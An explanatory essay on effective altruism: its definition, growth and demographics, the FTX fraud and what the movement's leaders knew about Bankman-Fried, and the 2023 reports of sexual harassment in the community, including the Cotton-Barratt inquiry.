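# Why effective altruism drew criticism, and why many who share its aims decline the name

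## What effective altruism is, and who counts as an effective altruist

Effective altruism (EA) is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find out how to help others most, and acting on the answer. The name also covers the community and organisations that have formed around it since about 2009. People in the movement have paid for malaria nets, campaigned against cages for hens and helped start a field of research on keeping advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe. They have also drawn heavy criticism, especially since late 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt and its chief executive Sam Bankman-Fried, a large donor to the movement, faced accusations of fraud. Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that by September 2026 the US defence department was posting the slogan "Americanism, not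 effective altruism". Many people who accept the movement's central moral commitment decline to call themselves effective altruists.

That commitment is impartial altruism, which means helping others while giving equal weight to equal interests, wherever people live and whatever their nationality. Many in the movement extend it to animals and to people not yet born. The best-known argument for it comes from the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 paper "Famine, Affluence and Morality", written partly in response to a famine in Bangladesh. Almost everyone agrees that if you pass a child drowning in a shallow pond, you ought to wade in, even if it ruins your clothes. Singer's explanation is that you can prevent something terrible while giving up little. The same is true of a child on another continent who is dying of a preventable disease, so if distance makes no moral difference, buying luxuries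 with money that could save that child looks a lot like walking past the pond. A critic can reject the last step by holding that nearness matters in itself, or that being the only person there does.

Singer's argument leaves open where the money should go, and the word "effective" refers to that choice. GiveWell, an American organisation that researches charities for donors, publishes estimates of what it costs each charity to save a life. According to GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025), the money it directed to the Against Malaria Foundation in 2022–2024 for insecticide-treated bednets saved a life for about $5,500 on average. The figure was about $3,500 for Helen Keller Intl's vitamin A programme. A donor with $38,500 could therefore expect to save seven lives with nets or eleven with vitamin A.

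A net costs about $6, but on GiveWell's figures it takes some 900 nets to save a life, because most children who sleep under one would have survived anyway. GiveWell calls the evidence for nets exceptionally strong and the evidence for vitamin A very strong, with results that vary from study to study, so a cautious donor could reasonably pick the nets even though vitamin A costs less per life saved. Either charity saves lives for far less than the governments of rich countries, which will typically spend over $1 million to save one life, about 180 times the cost of doing it with nets, according to *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction.

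Not every comparison of this sort has held up. Early advocates often compared the price of one guide dog, around $50,000 with training for its owner, with cheap operations said to cure blindness from trachoma, an eye infection. *Fact checking comparison between trachoma surgeries and guide dogs* pointed out that trachoma blindness is irreversible, so surgery can prevent it but not cure it. Jeff Kaufman (2023), in *Revisiting Guide Dogs and Blindness Prevention*, added that there were no high-quality evaluations of charities doing vision surgery, so interested donors had no well-tested option. By then most people in the movement had stopped using the example.

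### A project, with or without a duty

The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, has given the most careful definition. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019), he defines EA as both working out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources and using the findings to try to improve the world. He tentatively takes "good" to mean wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally. He treats two possible worlds containing the same people as equally good if each person in one can be paired with someone in the other who is exactly as well off. For example, a world in which Ana is healthy and Ben is ill is as good as one in which they have swapped places.

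Someone who counts compatriots for more than foreigners fails this test. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst off can pass, because the test does not require adding up wellbeing into a total. The definition also includes no duty. Singer thinks we are obliged to give, and MacAskill's effective altruist may agree, or may simply find giving a good way to live.

Those gaps are why MacAskill denies that EA is utilitarianism under another name. Utilitarianism holds that the right act is whichever produces the most wellbeing in total, so a utilitarian must sacrifice her own interests whenever others would gain more, and may use any means that produce the best result. MacAskill's definition demands no sacrifice, and he describes a strong norm in the community against reasoning that the ends justify the means. He says he wanted a broad concept that people of many moral views could endorse.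 But the community's views are less varied than the concept allows. In a 2017 survey of the community that he cites, 52.8% leaned towards utilitarianism, and 56.5% thought of EA as a duty or obligation, while 37.7% called it an opportunity.

Impartial altruism is also broader than EA. Someone who cares equally about famine victims everywhere and sends money to whichever appeal arrives next, without ever comparing appeals, is impartial but is not practising effective altruism.

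### How the movement grew

GiveWell came first, set up in 2007 by Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who worked in finance and had struggled to find good data on charities. In November 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and MacAskill, with Bernadette Young, launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities; 64 people joined in the first year, according to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*. In February 2011 MacAskill and Ben Todd started 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers. It initially promoted "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income, and later acknowledged that it had promoted the idea too heavily. In October 2011 MacAskill asked colleagues for a name for "someone who pursues a high impact lifestyle", to replace the joking term "super-hardcore do-gooder". The two Oxford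 groups also needed a parent legal entity, and that December seventeen people voted to call it the "Centre for Effective Altruism". Its founders did not intend the Centre to have a public presence, but the name caught on.

The definition doesn't commit effective altruists to working on poverty or any other particular problem. They compare problems such as malaria, factory farming and AI risk to decide where the next dollar or hour should go, which they call cause prioritisation, and many of them have changed their answers over time. Before 2014, GiveWell funded only global health and development. From about that year Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, spent more and more on reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. According to MacAskill's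 breakdown, 42% of Open Philanthropy's 2017 spending went to global health and development, 15% to risks from advanced AI and 10% to farm animals. According to the EA Forum history, by 2022 about a third of the movement's funding went to existential risk and to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time.

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has long been the largest funder of these causes. Its money comes mainly from Good Ventures, which belongs to Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Global health remains a very large part of what it funds. In July 2026, it promised GiveWell's chosen programmes nearly as much for a single year as it had committed to them over the previous decade (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). GiveWell also has more than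 35,000 donors of its own, according to its *Metrics Report 2025*.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the movement's conferences and online forum and supports its local groups. It had 66 staff at the end of 2025, according to CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026). By then it was the last project left inside Effective Ventures (EV), the pair of British and American charities that legally housed CEA, 80,000 Hours and several other projects during the FTX affair.

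### No members and no leader

Effective altruism has no formal membership. Giving What We Can has pledgers, and CEA decides whom to admit to its larger conferences, but nobody owns the name or can expel anyone from the movement. CEA's chief executive, Zach Robinson, wrote in *Three journeys for effective altruism* that he wanted CEA to be a leader but not "the leader of the EA movement". This accurately describes the formal position but understates how much influence a few people have. In 2023 roughly 70% of the money for building up the movement came from Open Philanthropy, so its staff had a great deal of say over which projects grew.

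Effective altruism has no membership list, so the size of the movement depends on who is counted. The researcher David Moss estimated in 2019 that the community had between 4,700 and 10,000 people. *Effective altruism in depth* says that "tens of thousands" of people apply the idea in more than 70 countries. The two figures come from different years, and the second counts people who use the idea rather than people who belong to the community.

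The best data on who belongs to the effective altruism community come from the EA Survey, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities runs. The 2024 survey had 2,078 respondents. Nolan and Forlini report that 68.8% were men, 75% were white, and the average age was 32.4, while 70% leaned left and fewer than 5% leaned right. These figures may not represent the whole community, because respondents chose to take part and people on its edges probably answer less often than people at its centre. Nobody knows the community's true make-up.

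Who counts as an effective altruist matters because highly engaged and less engaged people have different priorities. Pedersen and Moss, in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, found that AI risk tied with global health and poverty as respondents' top priority. They also asked people to divide the movement's resources among broad groups of causes. Highly engaged respondents gave about 39% to longtermist causes and 30% to helping people in the near term, while less engaged respondents gave 30% and 46%. So the criticism that effective altruists put the far future ahead of today's poor fits highly engaged respondents, on average, but not less engaged ones.

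When somebody calls a person an effective altruist, they may mean any of four things:

- the person holds the ideas, whether or not they act on them;
- the person gives or works by the ideas, for instance by choosing charities on evidence of cost per life saved;
- the person belongs to the community, going to its events, writing on its forum or making friends there;
- the person, or their employer, takes money from the movement's donors.

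Inês, a hypothetical malaria researcher in Lisbon, thinks that a child in Niger matters as much as a child in Portugal and that donors should compare charities by their results, so she is an effective altruist by belief. She is not one by practice, because she gives only a little each year, to the hospice that nursed her father, and she chose her field because she liked parasites. Nor is she one by community, since she has never been to an EA conference and would be puzzled to hear a colleague call her an EA. But Coefficient Giving funds her laboratory, so a journalist tracing the movement's money would include her. If she started giving a tenth of her salary to charities that GiveWell recommends, she would also count by practice, even if she still didn't call herself an effective altruist.

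Switching between these meanings causes confusion. A critic might count everyone like Inês to show how widely the movement has spread its influence, then describe them all with survey figures about young, left-leaning men. Advocates switch meanings too. *Effective altruism in depth* counts anyone who applies the movement's principles as "participating in effective altruism", which includes many people who would reject the label. *Some quick notes on effective altruism* describes it as "weirdly difficult" to separate agreeing with the ideas from having the identity, since people tend to treat being an EA as a yes-or-no matter. Some people avoid that choice by calling themselves "EA-adjacent", meaning that they share many of the ideas or contacts but not the label.

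### Judging a criticism

Complaints about effective altruism range from fraud to moral philosophy. For each one, it helps to ask whether the factual claim is true, whether it counts against the ideas, the institutions or only some individuals, and whether it would apply equally to comparable movements.

The question about ideas, institutions and individuals is the hardest to answer well. MacAskill separates objections that would show EA to have little or no place in our moral lives from "in-house" debates about how to do the most good. Critics often say, for example, that effective altruists neglect political reform. He replies that if someone showed a reform did more good than bednets, effective altruists would have a reason to support it, but effective altruism would not be refuted. That is right up to a point, but if every mistake is treated as a failure to apply the ideas properly, no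 number of mistakes could count against them. MacAskill allows that a critic might blame the neglect on the community's way of thinking, though he prefers other explanations. Bad conduct does count against the ideas if they recommend it or make it noticeably more likely, and against an institution if the people in charge knew about it, rewarded it or made no effort to find out.

A criticism that applies to most universities, churches and political campaigns is no reason to single out effective altruists. It can still be serious, since harassment is just as bad when it is common elsewhere. And people who ask for money on the ground that they weigh evidence unusually well invite a stricter standard for how they weigh it than fundraisers who make no such claim.

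One complaint, which Nolan and Forlini mention as material for inflammatory posts online, is that effective altruists want open borders. This is true of some. MacAskill points to a website promoting far freer migration, run by a member of the community, and to Open Philanthropy's grants to groups working on the subject. The movement's ideas also lend some support, because anyone who counts foreigners' wellbeing equally has to count everything a migrant stands to gain. But the case for open borders also needs premises about economics and politics that an impartial altruist may well reject, and some free-market economists reach the same conclusion independently of the movement. The complaint therefore describes a real tendency, which people who put compatriots first have good reason to dislike, but it is not evidence of anything sinister.

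## The FTX fraud and what the movement's leaders knew

FTX is the case most people have in mind when they say effective altruism went wrong, and the basic facts are no longer in serious doubt. Sam Bankman-Fried, until then the movement's most famous example of earning to give, took billions of dollars from his customers. People still argue over how much of the blame also belongs to the ideas he professed and to the people and organisations that befriended him.

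### From earning to give to bankruptcy

In 2012 Bankman-Fried, then a physics student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had lunch with MacAskill, who was visiting universities to promote earning to give. The venture capital firm Sequoia described the meeting in a 2022 profile, which it took down after FTX collapsed. Readers quoted the profile at length in the comments on MacAskill's *A personal statement on FTX* (2022). In the profile, MacAskill argues that the best way to do good is often to make as much money as possible and give it away, and Bankman-Fried replies, "Yep. That makes sense." Sequoia had invested in FTX and wanted people to admire its founder, so the scene may be polished. But Bankman-Fried did follow the advice, taking a job at the Wall Street trading firm Jane Street and giving away much of his pay.

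Bankman-Fried left Jane Street in 2017, and MacAskill offered him a job at CEA as director of business development. Almost at once, he and Tara Mac Aulay, then CEA's president, started a cryptocurrency trading firm called Alameda Research. Many of its first employees and lenders were also effective altruists. Within months the firm was losing money and the staff were fighting. In early 2018 Mac Aulay and a large group of colleagues quit. According to her husband's comment on MacAskill's statement, they left at least partly because of concerns about Bankman-Fried's business ethics.

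Bankman-Fried kept Alameda, and in 2019 he opened FTX, an exchange where customers could deposit money and trade cryptocurrencies. An exchange should hold its customers' deposits and earn its money from fees. FTX let Alameda draw on the deposits. Its software exempted Alameda from the rule that closed out other traders' losing positions, and gave it a practically unlimited credit line. Alameda spent customers' money on investments, political donations and Bahamian property. When its lenders called in their loans in mid-2022, it used more of the customers' money to repay them.

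The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 to make grants for longtermist causes. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who had worked at Open Philanthropy, ran it, and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser. By September the fund had committed about $160 million. This was a huge amount of new money for people in the movement, and many of them changed jobs or started organisations because of it.

On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth was in a token that FTX had issued. A rival exchange announced that it would sell its holdings of the token, and customers rushed to withdraw their money. FTX was about $8 billion short and couldn't pay them. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

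### The sentence, the appeals and the repayments

A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and in March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11.02 billion. Kaplan later refused him a new trial. On 12 June 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction, in the same week that Bankman-Fried applied for a presidential pardon, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). Li (2026) reported in *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried insists he's innocent in exclusive prison interview* that Bankman-Fried would welcome a pardon from President Trump but denied lobbying the White House for one.

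He then petitioned the Supreme Court on 10 September 2026, and the government had until 16 November to respond, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026). He asks the justices to decide whether prosecutors in a case like this may tell the jury about victims' losses, and whether such a crushing fine is constitutional, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*.

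Many FTX customers are getting money back, as Bankman-Fried's defenders often point out, but the bankruptcy plan values their claims in dollars at the prices of November 2022, when the market was close to its bottom. A customer who had one bitcoin on FTX has a claim for about $16,900. With interest she might receive $20,000, while a bitcoin cost more than $100,000 in the summer of 2025. The FTX estate, which gathers the bankrupt company's assets and pays its creditors, raised part of the money by selling Bankman-Fried's investments, including a stake in the AI company Anthropic. It scheduled its fifth round of payments, about $900 million, for 31 July 2026 (FTX, 2026).

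Bankman-Fried had wanted to show the jury that his investments were sound and that everyone would eventually have been repaid. The appeals court rejected this defence, ruling that customers "were defrauded as soon as Bankman-Fried transferred their money" to Alameda, however sincerely he meant to return it, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026).

### Whether the ideas caused the fraud

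The best evidence that they did comes from Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, had been Bankman-Fried's girlfriend and pleaded guilty to her own part in the fraud. She testified in October 2023 that he called himself a utilitarian and thought that attempts to justify rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" on utilitarian grounds failed. The only rule that mattered to him, she said, was to do whatever would produce the most utility. She also testified that being around this view at work had made her more willing to lie and steal. She had a motive to spread the blame because she was hoping for a lighter sentence, but her account fits what he had said in public.

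In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen described to Bankman-Fried a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance of making everything disappear. Cowen asked whether he would play, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried said he would, provided the new Earths really were as valuable as the old one.

With a 51% chance of doubling a stake of 1 and a 49% chance of losing it, the expected value after one round is 0.51 × 2, or 1.02. After ten rounds it is 1.02 to the tenth power, about 1.22, so someone who cares only about expected value would keep betting everything. But he has money left after ten rounds only if he wins them all. The probability of that is 0.51 to the tenth power, about 0.12%, or one in 840, and he would then hold 1,024 times his starting stake. Under a standard result called the Kelly criterion, a gambler who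 wanted her money to grow as fast as possible over many rounds at these odds would stake only about 2% of it each time.

A small donor can reasonably care only about expected value and take risks with her donations that would be foolish with her pension. A second million dollars spent on bednets saves nearly as many lives as the first, whereas a second million adds much less to a rich man's own happiness than the first did. The argument is weaker when one donor supplies a large share of a movement's budget, because the organisations that hired people based on his promises can't easily survive his ruin. It also doesn't justify gambling with other people's deposits. Cowen's game stops at zero, but FTX ended about $8 billion below zero, and its customers bore the loss.

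Prominent effective altruists had warned against this sort of reasoning before the collapse. MacAskill listed several of the warnings in his November 2022 statement and wrote that a clear-thinking effective altruist should strongly oppose the idea that the ends justify the means. In his book *What We Owe the Future*, published three months before the collapse, he had argued that calculations that favour doing harm for a good cause are almost never correct in practice, and that doing harm may be wrong even when they are. Toby Ord had written in *The Precipice* that one person acting without integrity could stain the whole cause of protecting humanity's future. In a September 2022 essay, Holden Karnofsky argued that maximising anything is perilous. He thought the movement was mostly safe because most of its members held its central idea in moderation.

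Karnofsky's essay can support either side. It shows that a leader of the movement rejected Bankman-Fried's beliefs but could see how the movement's ideas might lead to them.

There is some doubt about how far Bankman-Fried acted on his philosophy. A few days after the bankruptcy, the journalist Kelsey Piper asked him, in messages that *Vox* published, whether his talk about ethics had been mostly a front, and he more or less agreed. He later said he had meant the sort of ethics companies use for public relations. MacAskill has come to doubt that Bankman-Fried made a careful calculation. He cites Eugene Soltes, a Harvard professor who interviewed dozens of white-collar criminals and found that most had barely thought about the harm they were doing. Judge Kaplan saw more calculation, saying at the sentencing that Bankman-Fried had known his conduct was criminal and regretted only having made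 a bad bet on the chance of being caught.

One commenter on MacAskill's *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024) argued that FTX differed from other scams because most of the small group that ran it were effective altruists, and to some degree they justified what they did in the movement's own terms. The same commenter also asked why effective altruists, who make up about a millionth of the world's population, have committed more than a tenth of the largest financial frauds in history. This argument is weaker because the tenth consists of a single case, and one fraud by a vegan wouldn't tell us much about vegans.

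I think this charge is about half right. Effective altruism as MacAskill defines it does not recommend fraud, and many people have committed enormous frauds without a philosophy to justify them. A competent utilitarian would also have condemned this one, since any honest estimate had to include the ruined customers and the damage to every cause that Bankman-Fried supported. But someone who treats honesty as a rule of thumb will drop it when he calculates that dishonesty would do more good, and he is most likely to get the calculation wrong when he has the most to gain. That made the fraud easier to rationalise for Bankman-Fried and, if Ellison's testimony is accurate, for her. More than half the community leaned towards utilitarianism, and its leaders encouraged ambition, so they had reason to expect that a few people would reason this way.

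### The warnings

In March 2023 Charlotte Alter reported in *Time* that people who had worked with Bankman-Fried began warning the movement's leaders about him in 2018. She had spoken to seven people with knowledge of the matter. By her account, the leaders who had heard of the concerns included MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky.

Some of the complaints were about bad management, but others alleged dishonesty. A commenter on *Personal reflections on FTX* quotes *Time*'s extracts from a document that the people who left Alameda had written. They accused Bankman-Fried of "misreporting numbers" and of failing to tell investors about poor results. His colleagues did not trust him alone in investor meetings. "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain," they wrote. One of them told *Time* that Bankman-Fried had kept all the money in a single pool.

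These claims were made before FTX existed. Another commenter pointed out that a firm trading with its own capital normally keeps it in one pool, so the pooling was weaker evidence than it looks in hindsight. The accusation of lying to investors has no such innocent explanation, and if it was true, nobody should have trusted Bankman-Fried with deposits.

MacAskill says he heard about the dispute only after it was over, mostly from people who had left or cut back their investment. He says they described Bankman-Fried as reckless and uninterested in management. By late 2021 he had concluded only that Bankman-Fried might be difficult to work with, partly because the investor most involved in the dispute had kept some money in Alameda afterwards. He now thinks the complaints foreshadowed what happened.

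At least one person was still worried later on, according to a message that *The New Yorker* published from a Slack channel the movement's leaders used. The writer warned that Bankman-Fried's reputation was very bad in some circles, was closely tied to effective altruism, and might get much worse. The writer treated this as a public relations problem and assumed somebody was already working on it.

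The usual reply is that FTX deceived professional investors too. Sequoia invested over $200 million. Temasek, the Singaporean state investor, examined the company for about eight months and lost $275 million. Several commenters on *A personal statement on FTX* argued that anyone who had spotted the fraud could have made a fortune by betting against FTX, so it seems unfair to expect charity workers to have done better than the market.

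I think this reply succeeds for the people who received grants. A biologist with a Future Fund grant for pandemic research had no more reason to audit FTX than most people have to audit their employers. The reply works less well for MacAskill and Beckstead, who were better placed than the investors to know what Bankman-Fried was like. Temasek could study FTX's accounts, but it had not spent years among the people who quit Alameda. The movement's leaders needed only to ask those people what they had seen, and then be slower to praise Bankman-Fried. They could have done this without detecting the theft.

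It was easy to be suspicious of Bankman-Fried, but suspicion did not always protect people. In August 2022, one commenter asked a friend who traded cryptocurrency about him. The friend replied that Bankman-Fried seemed "a bit evil" and that there was barely any divide between the exchange and the trading firm. The friend was right, but he still lost most of his savings because he had left them on FTX.

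### What the inquiry covered

Effective Ventures (EV), the organization CEA was legally part of, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz interviewed dozens of people, read tens of thousands of documents, and finished by December 2023. EV reported that Mintz had found no evidence that anyone at EV, including its trustees and project leaders, had known about the fraud.

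That finding is useful, and I see no reason to doubt it, but hardly any informed critic had accused them of knowing about the fraud. EV's brief public summary did not answer the harder question of whether they had good reason to distrust Bankman-Fried and promoted him anyway. EV never published the full report, and the inquiry covered only EV, although people elsewhere in the movement had also received the warnings.

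Rebecca Kagan resigned from EV's American board in 2023 and explained publicly the next year that she had left because of how EV and the movement's leaders had behaved before and after the collapse. She believed that some leaders had ignored warning signs, presented Bankman-Fried as a good person and tied the community to FTX, and had then shown no interest in investigations or reforms. She wanted outsiders to investigate the whole relationship and publish what they found, but she supported EV's decisions to repay the money and break itself up. Her complaint carries weight because she had sat on the board and had nothing obvious to gain from it.

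The inquiry also kept people quiet. MacAskill writes in *Personal reflections on FTX* that he had a blog post ready in March 2023. As he remembers it, Mintz told him that publishing the draft would be right on the line where the firm would consider resigning, because his words might influence other witnesses. His own lawyers had already advised him to stay silent. The date when he could safely speak kept slipping, and he recorded his first long interviews on the subject in March 2024, sixteen months after the collapse. He writes that he still feels "pretty clueless" about what the right decision would have been.

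His readers disagreed about it. One, who had spent twenty years at a multinational company, agreed with the lawyers and thought the movement should say only that Bankman-Fried had defrauded it along with everybody else. Another replied that outsiders would not believe this just because effective altruists kept repeating it. He added that ordinary organisations do stay silent in a scandal, but they also quickly remove everyone close to it, deservedly or not. Effective altruists, he said, had declined to do that because it would be unfair and would not serve the truth. He thought this was a good reason, but argued that they could then hardly refuse a public, truth-seeking investigation on the ground that ordinary organisations don't hold them, and I find this hard to answer.

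Judging by the public evidence, the movement's leaders did not know about the fraud. They did hear serious complaints about Bankman-Fried's honesty and gave them too little weight. Nobody has published a proper account of who heard what, and when.

### The movement's good name

Bankman-Fried benefited from a reputation for goodness that effective altruists did much to build. 80,000 Hours held him up as a model of earning to give. Journalists wrote that he drove a Toyota Corolla and planned to give everything away, but fewer mentioned that he lived in a Bahamian penthouse worth more than $30 million.

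The clearest case involves Elon Musk, who was buying into Twitter in the spring of 2022 when MacAskill wrote to tell him that Bankman-Fried might want to join in. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for him. "Very much so!" MacAskill replied, adding that Bankman-Fried was devoted to humanity's long-term future. A lawsuit later made the texts public. In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill explains that Bankman-Fried saw Twitter as a good investment that would leave him with more to give away. MacAskill writes that his own aim "was just to introduce the two of them". He had been in touch with Musk because Musk had pledged to give away at least half his fortune, which would have been a gift of over $100 billion.

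All of that may be true, but he did more than make an introduction. He personally vouched for a man whom former colleagues had called a liar. As far as anyone knows, he did so in good faith, and the deal came to nothing.

It is harder to know how much the good name contributed to the fraud. I doubt many customers chose FTX because its founder cared about pandemics. They had seen the Super Bowl advertisement, or they liked the fees. His reputation probably mattered more to recruits, reporters and politicians. The movement's most direct contribution came earlier, when effective altruists provided Alameda with staff and loans that few others would have offered a 25-year-old with no record in the business.

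MacAskill accepted much of this charge within days. He wrote in his statement that some of the goodwill towards FTX came from ideas he had spent his career promoting, and that he was ashamed if that goodwill had "laundered fraud". I think the charge is fair. Universities and museums also flatter rich donors, and have had to take donors' names off buildings, but they don't usually persuade people to get rich so that they can donate, as effective altruists did with Bankman-Fried.

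### Conflicts of interest and the money EV returned

Beckstead sat on both of EV's boards while he ran the Future Fund, which gave EV money. MacAskill sat on the British board while he advised the Future Fund. Claire Zabel, another British trustee, worked at Open Philanthropy, EV's largest funder. None of this was secret or illegal, and in a small field the same few people often hold several roles. But trustees are supposed to ask hard questions about donors, and these trustees would have had to ask them about their friends and employers.

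One commenter on *Personal reflections on FTX* noticed a further problem. When a university mishandles a scandal, its many donors can threaten to leave, and their threats are a rough proxy for public opinion. EV had only one donor it could not do without, and that donor was an insider. So hardly anyone with power over EV was in a position to insist on answers.

After FTX collapsed, its estate could demand money back, because American bankruptcy law lets an estate recover some payments that a company made before it failed, even from recipients who did not know anything was wrong. In December 2023 EV agreed to pay the estate $26.8 million, which was everything its two charities had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, and the estate gave up its claims in return. Other recipients of money from failed companies have fought for years to keep a share of it. EV was right to return the full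 amount, though doing so also spared it a lawsuit in which its leaders would have had to answer hostile questions under oath.

MacAskill and Beckstead stepped back from decisions about FTX and later left the boards. Britain's charity regulator opened its own inquiry into EV's British arm and was satisfied with the steps the trustees had taken to protect its money after the collapse. EV also decided to split into independent projects, each with its own board. Separately, Julia Wise of CEA worked with Ozzie Gooen and Sam Donald on a project that recommended better conflict-of-interest policies and whistleblower protections.

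Since the break-up, a scandal at one project no longer puts all the others in legal danger. The break-up does less about the shortage of independent money, because organisations with separate boards can still depend on the same funder. The governance before 2022 was poor by the standards of large charities, though probably ordinary for young ones that had grown very fast. Better governance might not have exposed Bankman-Fried, but it would have made it more likely that somebody without a stake in his success took the complaints from 2018 seriously.

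### Caroline Ellison at Manifund

In September 2026, Manifund, a website through which donors fund charitable projects, announced that it had hired Ellison, who had served her prison sentence. In *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026), Austin Chen, who hired her, says that he liked her writing, believes in redemption, and felt a debt to the Future Fund, which had given seed money to his earlier company. He also thinks she is good at the work. She had built a tool that found several wrongly recorded transactions in Manifund's database, with values in the five and six figures.

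Ellison had by then been working there for two months, on a trial basis from 13 July and full-time from 10 August, and had been helping users under the name "Carol". Chen apologised for what he called a "minor deception" but still endorsed it, saying that famous people often work under other names. Ellison wrote that she had not wanted a public announcement while she might still lose the job at the end of the trial period.

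Cate Hall replied that the hiring showed "truly terrible judgment" and would probably damage other effective altruist organisations as well as Manifund. Another reader noticed that most of Chen's reasons were personal, and asked whether he had advertised the job or considered anyone else.

I have some sympathy with Chen. Ellison confessed, testified and went to prison, and she has to work somewhere. A movement that believes in judging people by evidence can reasonably judge her by her current work. But Manifund handles other people's money, and its users had no chance to decide whether they minded dealing with someone who had helped to steal customers' deposits. Some of them wouldn't have minded, and Chen could have found out by telling them in July.

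## Reports of harassment, racism and extravagance in the community

Within three months of the FTX bankruptcy, effective altruists also faced criticism that had little to do with cryptocurrency. Women described sexual harassment, an old racist email by one of the movement's best-known thinkers came to light, and newspapers discovered that EV had bought a manor house near Oxford. Some of these complaints concern the movement's own organisations, while others concern people connected to it through shared houses, venues or friends.

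### What seven women told *Time*

On 3 February 2023 *Time* published accounts from seven women connected to the movement, who described misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. The magazine interviewed more than 30 people and checked the women's accounts with others involved, with people the women had confided in soon afterwards, and against messages and documents. This is good journalistic evidence, but not a finding against any of the men, most of whom the magazine did not name.

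Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, who had found effective altruism as a student in India, said that men at informal gatherings in the San Francisco Bay Area tried three times in one year to recruit her into polyamorous groups, and shamed or pressured her when she refused. Another woman was 22 and in college when a prominent man nearly twice her age told her over dinner that sexual relationships between older men and very young women were a good way to pass on knowledge.

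The women partly blamed the community's way of life. Its members worked, socialised and often lived together, so a man who made an advance at a party might also have a say over a grant or a job. Most people with that sort of power were men, in a movement that was about 70% male. Some men presented polyamory as the more rational choice, which made refusing it look like a failure of reasoning. Members also tended to handle complaints among themselves.

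One case took place in a shared house in San Francisco. A man who helped run the house was accused of sexual misconduct by a former girlfriend, and the woman who ran it with him said he had once climbed into her bed without her consent. Both women went to the police. He denied both accusations. The other residents used a shared document to debate what to do. One of them wrote in it that 1% to 10% of people have committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, so the chance of living with someone who had "done something horrible" was between 27% and 96%.

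The arithmetic is correct for a person with 31 housemates, since 0.99 to the 31st power is 0.73 and 0.9 to the 31st power is 0.04. But the residents had to decide about one man, and the calculation leaves out the two women's accusations against him. Suppose a man picked at random has a 5% chance of being guilty, and two such accusations are twenty times as likely against a guilty man as against an innocent one. The chance that the accused man is guilty is then about 51%. Those inputs are guesses, but anyone reasoning about the case with numbers needed similar estimates.

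The residents brought in a mediator known in the community. Both women remember her casting doubt on the accuser, and one remembers her saying never to go to the police. The mediator told *Time* that the women had misrepresented her words and that she often advises against involving the police because it can traumatise people again.

No effective altruist organisation ran that house, and only about a third of its residents were effective altruists. Others belonged to the rationalist community, a network that grew around the website LessWrong and shares the movement's interest in careful reasoning and AI risk. A month later, Bloomberg reported on misconduct among rationalists. *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg* quotes Bloomberg's account of a woman whose peers dismissed stories about male leaders as minor flaws compared with the threat of an AI apocalypse. CEA could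 ban such men from its conferences, but it couldn't evict or fire them.

Julia Wise, who handled complaints at CEA and received about 20 a year, made a similar point to *Time*, asking how anyone could tell a community problem from "a Bay Area problem". That was a fair question about the house, but it did not help explain another of the seven accounts, which concerned a trustee of the charity that employed her.

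### The trustee and the inquiry

A woman told *Time* that an influential man had arranged for her to fly to Britain for a job interview, that she found she was expected to stay at his home, and that he then told her he needed to masturbate before seeing her. The man was Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher on EV's British board, who resigned on 11 February 2023. The remaining trustees (Zabel, Beckstead and colleagues) wrote in a statement that his account differed in scope and emphasis but that he believed he had made significant mistakes. He apologised publicly on 20 February and later, in *A statement and an apology* (Cotton-Barratt, 2023), added reflections on his blind spots about attraction and power.

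The woman had reported him to Wise in 2021, several years after the event. Wise talked to him about his behaviour, warned some of his colleagues and arranged for the researchers he mentored to be invited to bring her any concerns. The woman wrote back that she felt relieved. But Wise was a friend of Cotton-Barratt's, and CEA was legally part of the charity he helped to govern. Wise did not tell the full boards until the article appeared. When a reader asked whether anyone would have investigated him without it, Wise said she hoped she would eventually have seen that there was more to do, but that she might not have.

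Effective Ventures' two boards hired the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills to investigate. In January 2024 Effective Ventures reported that Cotton-Barratt had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in women who were younger and less influential than he was, and that several of them were upset by it. It also reported that some of these advances came after Wise had told him his behaviour was inappropriate, and that in at least one case he had kept trying to contact a woman who had asked him to stop. He said the last finding confused him, but he called the overall impression broadly accurate. The boards banned him from Effective Ventures' activities for two years from his resignation and required him to take training on sexual misconduct.

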